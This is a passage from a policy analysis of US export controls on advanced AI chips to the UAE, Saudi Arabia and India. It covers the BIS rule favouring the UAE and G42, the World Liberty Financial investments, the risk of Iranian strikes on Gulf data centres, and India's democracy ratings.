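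The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They include all five prospective tenants that Reuters named in 2025.

The promise to MGX is one sentence in the rule's introduction. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the regulations themselves don't include it, so shipments for MGX still need a licence. But the list covers only consignees and end users, so if MGX paid for servers that G42 received and used, the sale would apparently need no licence.

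Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives no role in these decisions to the Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review export licence applications.

BIS expects the wider use of licence exceptions to save exporters about 50 applications a year. The number of applications is a poor measure of how much technology will be exported, since the November 2025 approval alone covered up to 35,000 chips.

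### Nearly unrestricted, or vetted by name

Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. Lawyers who advise exporters are more cautious. Morgan Lewis writes that the rule does not generally ease exports of advanced chips to the UAE, and Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) stresses that BIS has identified the specific parties who qualify. Skadden calls the rule a "meaningful liberalization" with some limitations. Combs's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, dismissed some of the commentary as inaccurate and argued that the decision would strengthen AI security.

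Access to advanced chips has changed little for Emirati banks, universities and private data centre operators. If one of them wants chips of its own, the seller must still apply for a licence.

For recipients on the list, though, "near-unfettered" fairly describes how many chips they can get. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, the July rule contains no cap. It also does not subject G42's purchases to the kind of security and reporting conditions that Commerce required in November 2025. G42 may keep its monitoring system running, and has a strong reason to while it hopes for an extension, but its approval under the rule does not depend on doing so.

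BIS also does not vet most of the Emirati state by name. It approved government agencies as a class, naming only the defence ministry and armed forces, and set no end date. The approval excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees, which usefully prevents a ministry from using its own approval to have chips delivered to an unlisted contractor. But the government itself has more secure access than any other part of the UAE.

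The main legal limit on G42 is that its approval lasts 270 days, after which BIS could require a licence for every new shipment. The rule does not require G42 to return chips it has already received, so the company has a strong incentive to buy as many as it can before April 2027. Supply, money and construction will probably limit G42 more than the law does.

The exemption covers only shipments to or within the UAE. If G42 wanted to build in another country, the rules for that country would apply. Just Security therefore goes too far in writing that companies like G42 can now use these chips to build huge data centres "at home and abroad".

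Just Security warned in July that the change removed limits on Chinese access to chips over the internet, because those limits had been conditions of export licences that G42 no longer needed. The list of approved end users would probably not have closed this serious gap, since American law did not treat renting out a chip as exporting it.

The remote-access rule that BIS issued in November 2026 closes much of the gap. Its limit on renting compute to Chinese companies is in Part 744 of the regulations, and BIS wrote in July that being on the Emirati list does not override Part 744. G42 therefore cannot lawfully receive chips without a licence if the seller knows that G42 plans to rent large amounts of compute to a Chinese AI developer. Smaller rentals are still possible, and enforcing the limit requires someone to identify the customers.

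The July rule gives a few recipients almost unlimited access and leaves everyone else's access unchanged. Since those recipients include the whole government and its leading AI company, the rule is a much bigger concession to the Emirati regime than the phrase "approved entities" suggests.

### The reasons BIS gave

BIS justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's "status as a U.S. Major Defense Partner" and its contributions to American national security interests. BIS's only example of those contributions was Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. In the rule itself, BIS wrote that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" during the operation. BIS also cited the UAE's decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, its position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, and its investment in the United States, which BIS valued at over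 $1 trillion.

On the risk of leaks, BIS cited the UAE's "commitment to implementing effective export controls". It called the country a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and noted that an American export control officer works there with local authorities.

Neither democracy nor human rights appears among these reasons. The announcement refers to preventing the "misuse" of American technology, which could in principle include using it for repression, but BIS did not explain the word or mention how the Emirati government treats its own people. The omission matters beyond AI chips because Strategic Trade Authorization now lets Emirati government agencies receive some items that the United States controls for "crime control" reasons, a category that covers police equipment and exists partly to protect human rights.

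BIS gave reasons to expect that the UAE would prevent leaks and, less directly, that it would keep its commitments. It gave none for the other two of the four questions, which concern repression and accountability.

Some of the Commerce Department's own staff disagreed even about leaks. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* cites three former officials and two other people familiar with the matter, who said the administration had ignored warnings from the department's career staff. In her letter of August 5, Warren called the UAE a leading hub for the illicit diversion of controlled goods to the Middle East and China. She added that it belongs to none of the four export control regimes and has not tried to join any. BIS's claim of regional leadership could still be true if other Gulf states do worse, but leading the region is a low standard for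 a group whose other members have all joined at least three of the regimes.

Emirati officials cite India, which became a Major Defense Partner in 2016 and later entered A:5, as the precedent. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the UAE followed the same path. The comparison is only partly right, because India also belongs to three of the control regimes, while the UAE needed only a military partnership, or a military partnership and money. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) notes that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has A:5 status. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Washington used democracy as a tie-breaker among its partners in the region.

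Just Security argues that the United States got little in return. The UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American infrastructure, but appears to have made no new security commitments or visible concessions on China or Russia. This seems right for July 2026 alone. But G42 had by then removed its Huawei equipment and agreed to American monitoring, and the administration may have regarded the upgrade as a reward for those concessions. Such a reward leaves the United States less to bargain with later, which is probably why BIS put an end date on G42's approval.

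### Whether G42 will become an American company

BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to reapply for approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027", but it did not define "U.S. companies". The term could mean companies that are incorporated in the United States, have their headquarters there or are mostly owned by Americans, and each would require a very different change.

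The regulatory text is stricter than the introduction. Under a note to the list, the approval expires automatically on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for companies that have become American. Even if G42's ownership changed before then, the company would want BIS to confirm in writing that its approval continued.

Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mainly American owners, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised by The Jerusalem Post. On September 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was a new vehicle in the United States, but they had made no final decisions. G42 declined to comment. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported separate talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors, according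 to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*. No sale had been announced by early December, four months before the deadline.

American ownership would help most to prevent leaks, because owners in the United States could face prosecution if G42 let a Chinese company use its chips unlawfully, and American auditors could demand its records. It would do less to limit the host state's power over G42. The data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi, under Emirati courts and police, and the company would still depend on Sheikh Tahnoon's goodwill even if he gave up the chair. A new American owner might also lobby Washington on G42's behalf.

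The Next Web argues that ownership appeals to G42 because, unlike a licence, it would not need renewing. An operator planning a data centre of several gigawatts can hardly rely on permission that lasts nine months. But BIS can also remove an American company from the list, so ownership would make G42's access more secure but not permanent.

American customers do not seem to be waiting for the outcome. According to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, for work ranging from government permits to Mubadala's investments. OpenAI is on the list in its own right, and its approval has no end date.

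### World Liberty Financial

Between Trump's re-election and the chip approvals, companies linked to Sheikh Tahnoon put large sums into World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company partly owned by the president's family. Trump and his sons launched it in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons.

On January 16, 2025, four days before the inauguration, emissaries of Sheikh Tahnoon signed a deal with Eric Trump to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the deal a year later. According to KION, a California broadcaster citing the *Journal*, the buyers paid $187 million up front to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to Witkoff family entities. Senate Banking Democrats say Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

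A second deal followed in May 2025. World Liberty announced that MGX would use its stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. A stablecoin is a digital token that the issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of money, in this case one dollar. The issuer holds the dollars that buyers pay for the tokens and can earn interest on them. At an interest rate of 4%, the MGX deal would bring in:

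$2 billion × 0.04 = $80 million a year

Bloomberg estimated that about $30 million of this would go to the Trump family. The income lasts only while somebody holds the tokens, and Binance still held more than $2 billion of them in July 2025. Senate Banking Democrats describe MGX as owned and controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon, while CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) calls it state-backed. The distinction may not mean much, because Tahnoon is both an investor and a senior official.

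Those involved deny any connection with chips. A World Liberty spokesperson told Fortune that the claim was "100% false" and that it was ridiculous to hold a private American company to a standard that no similar company has to meet. The White House said that the president's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that there are no conflicts of interest. Trump told reporters, "I don't know about it", and said that his sons and family were handling the business (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026)). Helberg told Congress that the accusation assumed the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. He called this untrue because the United States wants to export AI chips.

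The timing is consistent with the suspicion, since the framework came four months after the stake, the approval of 35,000 chips ten months after, and the July rule eighteen months after. But the sequence does not establish a cause, and there are other explanations for each decision. Senate Banking Democrats list ten policies that benefited the UAE, but one of them, the end of the Diffusion Rule, also freed Poland and Switzerland from their caps. Humain got the same allowance as G42 in November 2025 although the World Liberty stake was Emirati, which gives some support to Helberg's argument. The July rule is harder to explain that way because only the UAE received it. Emirati help in the war and the World Liberty investment are both possible explanations.

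Nobody has yet established which explanation is right. In September 2025, Warren and Senator Elissa Slotkin asked the State Department's inspector general to investigate Witkoff and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. The reply in December included no commitment to investigate, according to Middle East Eye. A Senate resolution to reverse the chip exports, introduced on February 5, 2026, has had no recorded vote (The Lobby News, 2026).

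Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified that he took no part in conversations with World Liberty or the president's family about export restrictions on the UAE, according to an August 19 letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026). He did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had. In the letter, the office put that question to Lutnick and requested the records behind the decision. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that the stake was still drawing scrutiny in late November.

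Regime type matters here because one man in the UAE can direct an AI company, an investment company and the state's security policy. He can therefore make a private investment that serves a public aim without asking a parliament. In the United States, journalists and legislators exposed the deal and are asking about it, but a year and a half after the first payments they had not obtained the records that might show whether money bought the policy. If it did, accountability failed in Washington as well as Abu Dhabi. G42 would also face a commercial risk, because a later administration could remove the company from the list.

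### Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres

The largest physical threat to the Emirati data centres is Iranian attack, a risk that investors could not have learned about from any regime index. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, Iran struck back at the Gulf monarchies, and data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were among its first targets. Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have also threatened the Stargate campus, which The Next Web values at $30 billion.

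The war has weakened the commercial case for building in the Gulf. Just Security estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months before the war, compared with 24 in the United States. A six-month delay would turn that small lead into a four-month lag. Its authors also assume that shipping disruption adds 10% to construction costs other than computing equipment, and that war insurance costs 0.5% of capital spending a year. For a $30 billion site, the insurance alone would come to:

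$30 billion × 0.005 = $150 million a year

Under all three assumptions, the expected return is probably lower in the UAE than in the United States. The authors call these assumptions relatively conservative, but the result would change if peace returned and insurers cut their premiums. Satellite images suggest that construction at Stargate UAE has continued despite the fighting.

A democracy in the same place, with the same ties to Washington, would have faced much the same missiles. The alliance matters more than the form of government. The military partnership that helped the UAE into A:5 also gives Iran a reason to attack it. American monitoring and customer vetting do not protect against drones. A cloud company can protect its customers by keeping spare capacity in another region, and would need to do so in any country within range.

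## Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia is the closest comparison for the UAE. Both are closed autocracies ruled by royal families, and both depend on American weapons. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let the leading AI company in each country buy the same number of chips. Less than eight months later, BIS moved the UAE, but not Saudi Arabia, into group A:5.

Until then, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had both been in group B and in D:4, which triggers the licence requirement for AI chips. Now Amazon can send chips to its subsidiary in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but it needs one to send the same chips to Riyadh.

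### Who controls Humain

The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also the prime minister, chairs both. Control of Humain is therefore even closer to the top of the state than control of G42, whose chairman is a brother of the Emirati president. If an American official accused Humain of misusing its chips, the accusation would be against a company chaired by the head of government.

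Humain builds data centres, develops an Arabic language model called Allam, and sells a chatbot and its own computers. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reports that Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public but has not announced a date or size for the offering. A listing would probably require Humain to publish more about its finances, though the fund could keep control by selling only a minority of the shares.

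### What Humain planned, and what it received

In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would install several hundred thousand of its chips in Saudi Arabia over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s, a Blackwell model. On November 19, Humain raised the target to as many as 600,000 chips over three years. Hours later, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000:

35,000 / 600,000 ≈ 6%

Comparing the approval with Humain's new target makes the approval look smaller than it was. According to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*, the target included sites in the United States, where Humain needs no export licence. American partners can also apply for their own licences. Amazon (2025) plans to provide and run up to 150,000 AI chips with Humain, including its own Trainium chips, and xAI plans a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom.

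Humain had received at least some Blackwell chips by December 2025, and Just Security reports that some Saudi government services were using them. By the end of August 2026, Humain was also using AMD chips in the kingdom to serve customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The AMD chips may count towards the same allowance, because the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* approved "the equivalent of" 35,000 GB300s. Neither Just Security nor TradeArabia reports how many chips have arrived in total.

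Humain's latest plan is much more modest than 600,000 chips. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, describes an October agreement with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, beginning in late 2026. Of that capacity, 50 megawatts is for an American customer, whom The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. Even this plan might need further permission. If the 27,000 chips come on top of the 18,000 planned for the first phase, the total is:

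18,000 + 27,000 = 45,000

That is 10,000 more than Commerce approved for Humain in 2025, unless the American customer obtains its own licence for part of the order.

Humain probably faces constraints other than licences. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $24 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. The financing reported in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) would cover less than 3% of that. According to Just Security, Humain's executives also gave few specifics when asked about their plans on a prominent Saudi podcast in May 2026. The kingdom may therefore have less immediate use for unlimited chip imports than the 600,000 figure implies.

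### The security terms and the AI agreement

Humain's approval came with the same unpublished security and reporting requirements as G42's. Commerce said BIS was discussing the requirements with both companies and would monitor compliance.

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) that the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from Huawei. This is useful, but it covers only Humain. Huawei has run a cloud region from Riyadh since 2023, so other Saudi organisations can still use its services.

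A draft Saudi law could provide a stronger safeguard by letting foreign governments set up "data embassies", data centres inside the kingdom over which they would have sovereign control. EnterpriseAM, a regional business newsletter, cites a Bloomberg report that the United States could use the law to control computing power in Saudi Arabia and keep it from China. Even if the United States had legal control, Saudi Arabia would still control the building, the power supply and the guards outside.

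The chip approval followed a memorandum of understanding on AI, which the two governments reached on November 18, 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the memorandum gives the kingdom access to leading American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". According to Kelley, a technology reporter, the White House said it had no details to give when asked.

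Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister signed what appears to be the same agreement under the name Strategic AI Partnership. Their statement, printed in Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement*, covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, data centres, AI applications, training and investment. Saudi Arabia would contribute land, energy and its location, and the data centres would serve customers worldwide. The statement does not specify a number of chips, grant inspection rights or limit how the Saudi government may use AI. It is a statement of intent, and any binding terms are presumably in the licences.

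### The two monarchies side by side

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive AI chips without a licence | The government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies | Nobody |
| American defence status | Major Defense Partner (2024) | Major non-NATO ally (2025) |
| Iran war | "Key role", according to BIS | Reportedly refused bases for one mission; joint strike with the US in late July |
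| AI company's links to Huawei | G42 removed its equipment; alleged earlier transfer of technology | Humain promised not to buy its equipment |
| Investment in the United States | Over $1 trillion, according to BIS | Almost $1 trillion promised |
| Export control regimes | Member of none | Member of none |
| Pax Silica | Joined January 2026 | Not among the Gulf signatories in June 2026 |

The United States and Saudi Arabia have close defence ties. In November 2025, President Trump made Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally, a legal status that eases arms sales and military cooperation but does not oblige the United States to defend the country. He also approved future deliveries of F-35 fighters. The two governments signed a Strategic Defense Agreement, which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says expands the US military's access rights and commits Riyadh to sharing the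 cost of its defence. According to the Middle East news site Al-Monitor (2025), the agreement appeared to fall short of the NATO-style treaty that Riyadh had first sought.

This gives little reason to think Washington considered Saudi Arabia a lesser military partner. The label may still have mattered, since India is also a Major Defense Partner and is in A:5, while Pakistan is a major non-NATO ally and remains in D:4.

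The Jerusalem Post's *US, Saudi Arabia clashed during Iran war over Operation Project Freedom* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that Saudi Arabia refused to let US forces use its bases and airspace to escort ships through the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran war. The White House reportedly threatened to withhold missile interceptors in response. The quarrel was part of a wider split. *Gulf unity frays as Iran war tests Hormuz strategy* (Ben Ari, 2026) describes deep rifts among the Gulf states over diplomacy, military action and who should bear the burden.

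The most serious public allegation about links to China, which involves technology that China used in its missiles, concerns G42 and not Humain. If BIS had ranked the two companies by their China links alone, Humain would probably have come out ahead. However, by early 2026 G42 was building a monitoring system for American officials, and Humain has announced nothing comparable. BIS may have cared more about what it could now see than about what G42 had done in the past.

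BIS described the UAE's $1 trillion as investment in the United States, while the Saudi figure is a promise that grew from $600 billion in May 2025 to almost $1 trillion in November. The promise roughly equals the kingdom's annual economic output, so it would take many years to fulfil. An administration that wanted money already invested had some reason to prefer the UAE.

Export control capacity is the hardest item to judge. BIS praised the Emirati system in the July rule but did not mention Saudi Arabia. The UAE has more experience policing trade partly because far more goods pass through its ports. That traffic also creates more opportunities for smuggling, so better controls do not necessarily mean that fewer chips leak.

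### What changed between November and July

Commerce treated G42 and Humain alike in November 2025, although the UAE had by then been a Major Defense Partner for more than a year and both World Liberty deals had gone through. This suggests that neither these nor any other existing differences between the UAE and Saudi Arabia were enough on their own to get the UAE better terms.

Between the two decisions, the war began, the UAE joined Pax Silica, G42 worked on its monitoring system, and Emirati officials indicated that G42 would become mostly American-owned. These are better candidates for explaining the upgrade, and of these, BIS cited only the war as a reason. Pax Silica looks like the weakest candidate, because Qatar also joined in January and has received no similar upgrade. Saudi Arabia has not joined. Gulf News' *Major move* reports that Helberg, of the State Department, had held first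 talks with Riyadh but pointed out that the United States and Saudi Arabia already had a substantial bilateral AI deal.

However, the equal treatment in November may have been partly due to the crown prince's visit, since Commerce announced the approvals the day after he met Trump. Trump is unlikely to have wanted to give the UAE a better deal that week. If so, the UAE could already have had an advantage that became visible only later.

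The public evidence cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations for the July rule. Emirati support in the war, American oversight of G42 and the money paid to World Liberty would each give Washington a reason to favour the UAE, and most of these developed in the same few months. Payments to businesses tied to Trump's family do not clearly distinguish the two countries either, because Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund put $2 billion into the investment firm of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, in 2021. Internal Commerce Department records comparing the two countries might settle the matter, but nobody has released any.

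### Whether Saudi Arabia has obtained the Emirati terms

Ata (2026) reported in *Major US boost for UAE* that the UAE was the first Arab country in Country Group A:5. By early December 2026, BIS had not added Saudi Arabia or any other Arab country. Just Security expected Saudi Arabia and Israel to seek a similar arrangement and doubted that a rule favouring the UAE over both could last. Riyadh has made no public request, though it may well have made one in private.

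Emirati companies can apply to join the approved list, but Humain cannot, because the list covers only recipients in the UAE. BIS would have to write a new rule, though it could copy the Emirati one almost word for word and insert the names of Humain and the Saudi ministries.

Saudi conduct in the war has since moved closer to what Washington wanted. Knox (2026) reports in *Joint operation with US opens Saudi Arabia to barrage from Iran* that in late July the kingdom carried out its first openly announced joint strike with the United States, against targets in Iraq, which exposed it to retaliation from Iran and its allies. The Saudi defence minister told Vice President JD Vance that Riyadh still wanted de-escalation with Iran, according to an Axios report cited in Israel National News' *Despite Iran strikes* (2026). Four months after the strike, the kingdom had not received an upgrade. This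 is only weak evidence against the idea that Washington automatically rewards military help, because BIS often takes longer than four months to write a rule.

The politics had also become less favourable. Hancock reports that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and the Republican chairman of the House committee on China were pressing in November for tighter chip controls. The executive branch decides on licences, so the administration could still upgrade Saudi Arabia unless Congress passed a law to stop it.

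### What the comparison says about regime type

V-Dem classes both Saudi Arabia and the UAE as closed autocracies, its lowest category, so this classification cannot explain why BIS treated them differently. The UAE scores slightly higher with both Freedom House and V-Dem, but attributing its upgrade to these gaps would be far-fetched, since BIS gave no reason of that kind.

The most common objection to the Gulf deals has the same problem. Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment warned, according to The Decoder, that the United States could lose control over the future of AI to political systems that fundamentally cannot be trusted. That may justify caution about both countries, but it doesn't help an official choose between them.

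Two cases do not show that regime type never matters. Neither country is a democracy, so comparing them cannot show how Washington would have treated a democracy in the same position. The nearest example is Israel, which is usually counted as a democracy and fought Iran alongside the United States. Israel is not in A:5 either, but it is in A:6, and exporters do not need a destination licence to send AI chips there. It therefore has easier access to chips than Saudi Arabia. Israel's status predates the AI chip controls and probably reflects the fact that it follows the export control regimes' rules without being a member. Still, someone arguing that Washington favours democracies could fairly cite Israel.

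## India

Raters disagree about India, though they agree about the two Gulf monarchies. V-Dem has called the country an electoral autocracy since its 2021 report, but India scores better on other indices. An official who wanted to supply chips only to democracies would have to choose which rating to use. The choice would matter a great deal because India has a huge population and a fast-growing data centre industry.

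### Why V-Dem downgraded India

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index adds civil liberties and checks on the executive to the electoral index. India scored 0.26 on it for 2025, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). Nord and colleagues calculate that the score has fallen by 0.309 since 2008, more than half of its earlier level of about 0.57. Of the 24 countries that V-Dem lists as sliding from a previously stable level, only Hungary and Serbia have lost more. India now ranks 105th of 179, down from 100th a year earlier.

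Most of the evidence concerns what happens between elections. Nord and colleagues blame Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his Hindu-nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) for declining freedom of expression, a less independent press, harassment of critical journalists, and attacks on civil society and the opposition. The Wire, citing the same report, adds that parliament does less to investigate government wrongdoing and that the government consults less widely before important decisions. India's worst ranking, 138th, is on the egalitarian component, which measures how equally social groups enjoy rights and power.

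V-Dem now classifies India as an electoral autocracy from 2017 onward, but it first reported the change in 2021. (One sentence in the 2026 report calls India an "electoral democracy since 2017", which must be a slip, because the report's table lists India as an electoral autocracy.) V-Dem recalculates all its past scores every year as it adds experts and data. This helps historians, but an official who consulted V-Dem in 2018 would have read that India was a democracy, and would have learned only in 2021 that it had already stopped being one.

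### The objections and the raters' reply

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissed the raters behind the 2021 downgrade as "self-appointed custodians of the world". But his government has taken rankings seriously. According to openDemocracy, it told ministries to track India's position in global indices and propose ways to raise it, and assigned the Democracy Index to the Law Ministry. A state think tank said the exercise would bring about reforms and also present "an accurate image of India to the world", but a ministry can work on the country's image without making any reforms.

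Economists advising the government have argued more carefully that Freedom House, EIU and V-Dem rely almost entirely on perceptions, and that these perceptions cost India money. The ratings feed into the World Bank's governance indicators, which make up roughly 18–20% of a country's sovereign credit rating. They also find some of the results implausible, in particular that India's recent scores are about as low as during the Emergency of 1975–77, when Indira Gandhi's government jailed its opponents, censored the press and postponed elections.

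The comparison with the Emergency is probably the best of the Indian objections. Opposition parties now govern several large states, which was hardly possible in 1976. The comparison does not quite refute the score, because an index that combines many indicators can give similar totals to a short, severe suspension of rights and a long, partial erosion of them. But it is a good reason not to treat the total as a description of how India works.

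Open Magazine's *Assembly Elections 2026* (2026) argues against the label by quoting the commentary in which four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticise the annual report for weighting its averages by population and for choosing arbitrary start dates for each country's decline. The quotations are accurate, but they weaken the case for the label less than the article suggests. Weighting by population changes the world and regional averages but not India's own score. The four investigators prefer to compare every country over the same ten years, and India is still among the countries with a strong decline in that comparison. They also consider the quality of V-Dem's data "very high", which the article omits.

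The magazine finds it suspicious that India's scores began to fall in 2014 and fell faster from 2019, both years when the BJP won national elections. This timing is consistent with the BJP government having damaged democracy, but also with the experts disliking that government. V-Dem's start date of 2009 fits the second explanation rather badly, because a Congress-led government was then in office.

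Open Magazine also blames the label on liberal political scientists based in the West. V-Dem reports that 61% of its experts were born or live in the country they mainly rate. That figure covers the whole project, not just India, and Indian academics can share a bias as easily as foreign ones, so it only partly addresses the complaint.

Much of the dispute is about how to define democracy. The magazine argues that freedom of expression and association are separate from free and fair elections, and that V-Dem should not combine them in one measure of democracy. V-Dem includes them because voters cannot judge a government fairly if the press is afraid to report on it. Better data would not settle this disagreement, because someone who defines democracy by elections alone can accept all of V-Dem's findings about Indian journalists and still call India a democracy.

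### What Indian elections show

In the 2024 general election the BJP won 240 of the 543 seats in the lower house, down from 303 in 2019 and 32 short of a majority. Modi accepted the result and has since governed with the help of smaller parties.

Power also changes hands regularly in the states. The Congress party took Himachal Pradesh from the BJP in 2022 and Karnataka in 2023. The BJP took Rajasthan and Chhattisgarh from Congress in 2023, and Delhi from a third party in 2025. The states run most of India's police, so a national government that wanted to use AI surveillance everywhere would need the cooperation of state governments that its opponents control.

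The 2024 election was uneven. In the weeks before the vote, a federal agency arrested Delhi's chief minister, a prominent opponent of Modi, and the tax authorities froze the Congress party's bank accounts. The government said both agencies were enforcing the law. Mathrubhumi reports that the opposition leader, Rahul Gandhi, has since repeatedly accused the government of "vote chori" (vote theft).

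These results show that Indian elections are not a façade. V-Dem could still be right to call India an electoral autocracy, because that category also includes Hungary, where the opposition later won. The 2024 outcome would fit either a flawed democracy or a competitive authoritarian regime, since a government can lose seats in both.

How India is classified, though, matters less for accountability than what has happened there. Voters took away the ruling party's majority, and they can do so again. International IDEA records another example from July 2026, when several weeks of student-led protests ended in a minister's resignation, although the police response was disputed. Either event is hard to imagine in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

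### Export status and access to chips

BIS moved India from group A:6 to the more favoured A:5 in August 2018, citing India's status as a Major Defense Partner and its membership of three of the four export control regimes. China has blocked India's entry to the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Indian buyers can import AI chips freely today because India is in none of the D groups that trigger the licence requirement, not because of the move to A:5, although that move did help them buy many controlled goods.

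The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have ended this freedom by putting India in the middle tier, with a default cap of about 50,000 chips. In the Indian press, *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India* (Mathew, 2025) reported an assessment that the cap would not affect the country, because the government's IndiaAI Mission planned to start with only 10,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips). Outlook Business described the cap as annual, which made it look three times as large as it was.

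The reassurance did not age well. Business Today (2026) reports that by February 2026 the mission had secured roughly 38,000 GPUs. Sunil Gupta, who runs the Indian data centre company Yotta, told the magazine that the country was importing 20,000 to 25,000 high-end GPUs a year. Over the three years of the cap, that would come to:

3 × 20,000 = 60,000 to 3 × 25,000 = 75,000

Both figures exceed the cap, and the margin is wider if many of the chips are more powerful than an H100. Small orders and validated companies had separate allowances, so the rule would not have stopped all of the excess. But it would have forced Indian companies to compete for licences and made their expansion depend on the US government's approval.

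After the Trump administration dropped the rule, India sought some assurance that nothing similar would follow. In a joint statement on an interim trade deal in February 2026, India and the United States promised to increase trade in technology products "including GPUs". An analyst at the research firm TechInsights told Business Today that the statement suggested stable policy but did not bind the United States.

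India also avoided the licence requirement that BIS introduced in November 2026 for chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), said that the four Asian countries had acted as transshipment networks. BIS's rules are therefore stricter for Brazil and Malaysia, which V-Dem classes as democracies, than for India.

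Nvidia has made similar distinctions. *New rules of AI chip access* (Singal 2026) describes a reported whitelist of approved customers in parts of Asia, centred on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Japan is a liberal democracy and was in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule. The analysts Singal interviewed expected Indian buyers to keep their access but face more paperwork and slower deliveries, particularly smaller buyers.

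India's access to American models is less secure than its access to chips. When Anthropic's newest models were suspended in June 2026, Indian users lost access along with everyone else. ANI, an Indian news agency, reports in *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) that a senior Indian official, S. Krishnan, told the Americans, "We can't have abrupt cut-offs". Jacob Helberg of the State Department replied that the United States would release such models gradually to trusted partners. India is also funding its own AI models, which looks prudent after the suspension.

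### American investment and coalitions

American companies have committed tens of billions of dollars to India. In October 2025 Google announced $15 billion over five years for an AI data centre hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam. In December Microsoft promised $17.5 billion over four years, and Amazon $35 billion by 2030, although Amazon's figure covers all its Indian businesses. *Hyperscaler Heaven*, an October 2026 study by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, puts commitments from all investors at over $300 billion in a year. Rhodium expects India's operating data centre capacity to at least triple within three years.

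India's attractions are commercial. It offers a 20-year tax holiday, and Mumbai is cheaper to build in than any other major data centre hub except Shanghai. But the obstacles are serious. A typical project can need 30 to 40 separate approvals, and in the second quarter of 2026 the grid could not carry 11% of the country's solar power. Some of the $300 billion will probably never be spent.

India does not yet use much of the compute it has. Rhodium Group finds that domestic capacity is "severely underutilized" even at subsidised prices, so the new data centres will mostly serve foreign customers. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) makes a similar prediction about the 14 companies that won bids to supply the IndiaAI Mission in October. Rhodium Group warned that Chinese developers, who are short of chips, would be keen to rent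 the spare capacity. BIS's remote-access rule, issued a few weeks later, restricts only the larger rentals.

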